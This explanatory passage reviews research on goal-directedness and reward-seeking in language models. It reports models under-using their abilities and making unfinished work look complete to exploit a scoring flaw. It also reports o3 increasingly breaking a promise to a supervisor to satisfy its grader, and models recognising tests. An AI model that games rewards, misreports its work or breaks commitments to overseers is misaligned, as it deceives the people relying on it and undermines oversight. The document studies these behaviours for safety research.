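Two blocks picked at random from a set of five make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. Suppose the simulation predicts 17.3 cm for a model that measures well, but its towers average 16.6 cm. That is 1.6 cm above the random average instead of the predicted 2.3 cm, so its score is 1.6 / 2.3, or about 0.70. A model that measures poorly even when measuring is its only task might have a predicted height of 16.6 cm. If its towers also average 16.6 cm, it scores 1.

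Everitt and colleagues used four tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure blocks and build the tallest two-block tower |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Also build those towers, despite random errors and distracting text |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance |

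One study tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but both seemed to fall somewhat short when they had to gather information.

The most consistent problem was too few measurements. Every model measured a block fewer times when the measurement was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and the larger task's longer text did not explain the drop. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking them. This looks like the knowing-doing gap that Schmied and colleagues found in bandit tasks.

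The models did not always use the abilities they had. Although GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement when that was the whole task, they did no better than other models in the larger task that also required planning, so their scores were low. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and, apart from the Gemini models, in a similar order on a test of how readily they rebuilt a tower after it fell.

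Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer did not matter made them worse. Even with the encouragement, its results were still far below what its measuring ability would allow, so a lack of urgency in the prompt explains only part of the shortfall.

A low score would show a weak goal if the simulation had captured every ability the task requires. But knowing when to stop measuring while also planning a tower may be a separate ability, which a test with a single block would miss. Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always understood how to approach the larger tasks, which makes poor planning a less likely cause. They also note that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would work against careful measurement. A model can have goals other than the one in the prompt, and the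 score doesn't measure those. The study leaves out reasoning models because the ones the researchers tried often made up the environment's replies.

### When feedback leads a model to game the task

Reward in a prompt can also lead a model away from what the user wants. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tested four OpenAI models on tasks with a scoring flaw that let a model earn a high reward without doing the intended task. After a low score, the program showed the model its reward, asked it to reflect on how to do better, and let it try again with everything still in the context and its weights unchanged.

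In one task, a high score required making unfinished work look complete. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did so in 2% of runs with feedback and reflection. The other three models almost never did it in separate attempts but did it in up to 97% of runs with feedback and reflection, and the more capable models needed fewer rounds. Developers had trained all four models to be honest and helpful, so single-attempt tests would have been misleading about how they behave under repeated feedback. Feedback alone did not lead GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini to the most serious kind of gaming, in which a model alters the code that calculates its reward.

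These results support the claim that a model can pursue a goal set by the prompt, even at the expense of other instructions. They do not isolate the effect of the reward, because the feedback runs also added more attempts and a request to reflect. Gaming was also the only way to earn a high reward in these tasks, so a model that kept trying to raise its score was likely to end up gaming. In most real tasks, honest work would also raise the score, so models would probably game less often. The results can also be explained without a lasting desire for reward, since each run supplied the score and the request to improve it.

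### When training makes a model seek reward

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests for an aim that the prompt does not supply. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its answers, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect in ordinary use because, if the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model trying to satisfy the grader gives the same answers as one trying to satisfy the developer.

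The researchers set the grader's preferences against those of company leaders. They train two copies of a model to predict the text of thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards completing the task and company leaders who want honesty. In the other copy's documents, the two preferences are swapped. The researchers then give both copies the same task and compare their behavior. Changing only what the model believes about the grader would not be enough, because a helpful model might assume that users want whatever the grader rewards.

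They applied this to OpenAI's o3 at several points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it cannot finish the task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| What the documents say the grader rewards | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
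| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

Late in training, the model's reasoning often made the choice explicit. On 14 coding evaluations where the conflict was over harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the model also sided with the grader more on average as training went on. Its preferences changed comparatively little in documents where users conflicted with company leaders and the grader was left out, so growing obedience to authorities in general would not explain the trend.

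Højmark and colleagues checked the method on versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please users, the grader or company leaders. On short Python tasks, each version most strongly favored the party it was trained to please. They also tested a version that other researchers had trained to exploit scoring flaws. Its average shift toward the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

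Exploiting a flaw does not by itself show that a model seeks reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. It could do this out of habit, without considering how it is graded. The models that McKee-Reid and colleagues tested were shown their reward, so their gaming shows even less about what they would seek if they could not see it.

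The o3 results come closer than the bandit experiments to showing a lasting objective, because the model's tendency to side with the grader came from its weights rather than from an instruction to earn reward. However, they do not show that the model is a mesa-optimizer. The method does not establish whether the model searches for ways to please the grader, or whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, since a model may seek reward in coding but not in conversation.

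In a bandit experiment, the goal comes from the prompt, and the open question is how well the model pursues it. But in the o3 run, reinforcement learning strengthened an aim that nobody had asked for. Even the early version had had some of that training, so comparing it with the later one does not show how much reward-seeking, if any, a base model would have.

Højmark and colleagues also put the beliefs in documents rather than in the prompt because a capable model may recognize a stated grader preference as a test and do what it thinks the testers want. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 took a conflict between grader and user to be such a test and wrote the code in the user's preferred style. Recent models may also recognize a row of colored buttons as a test of exploration, in which case their choices would partly reflect what they think a good result looks like.
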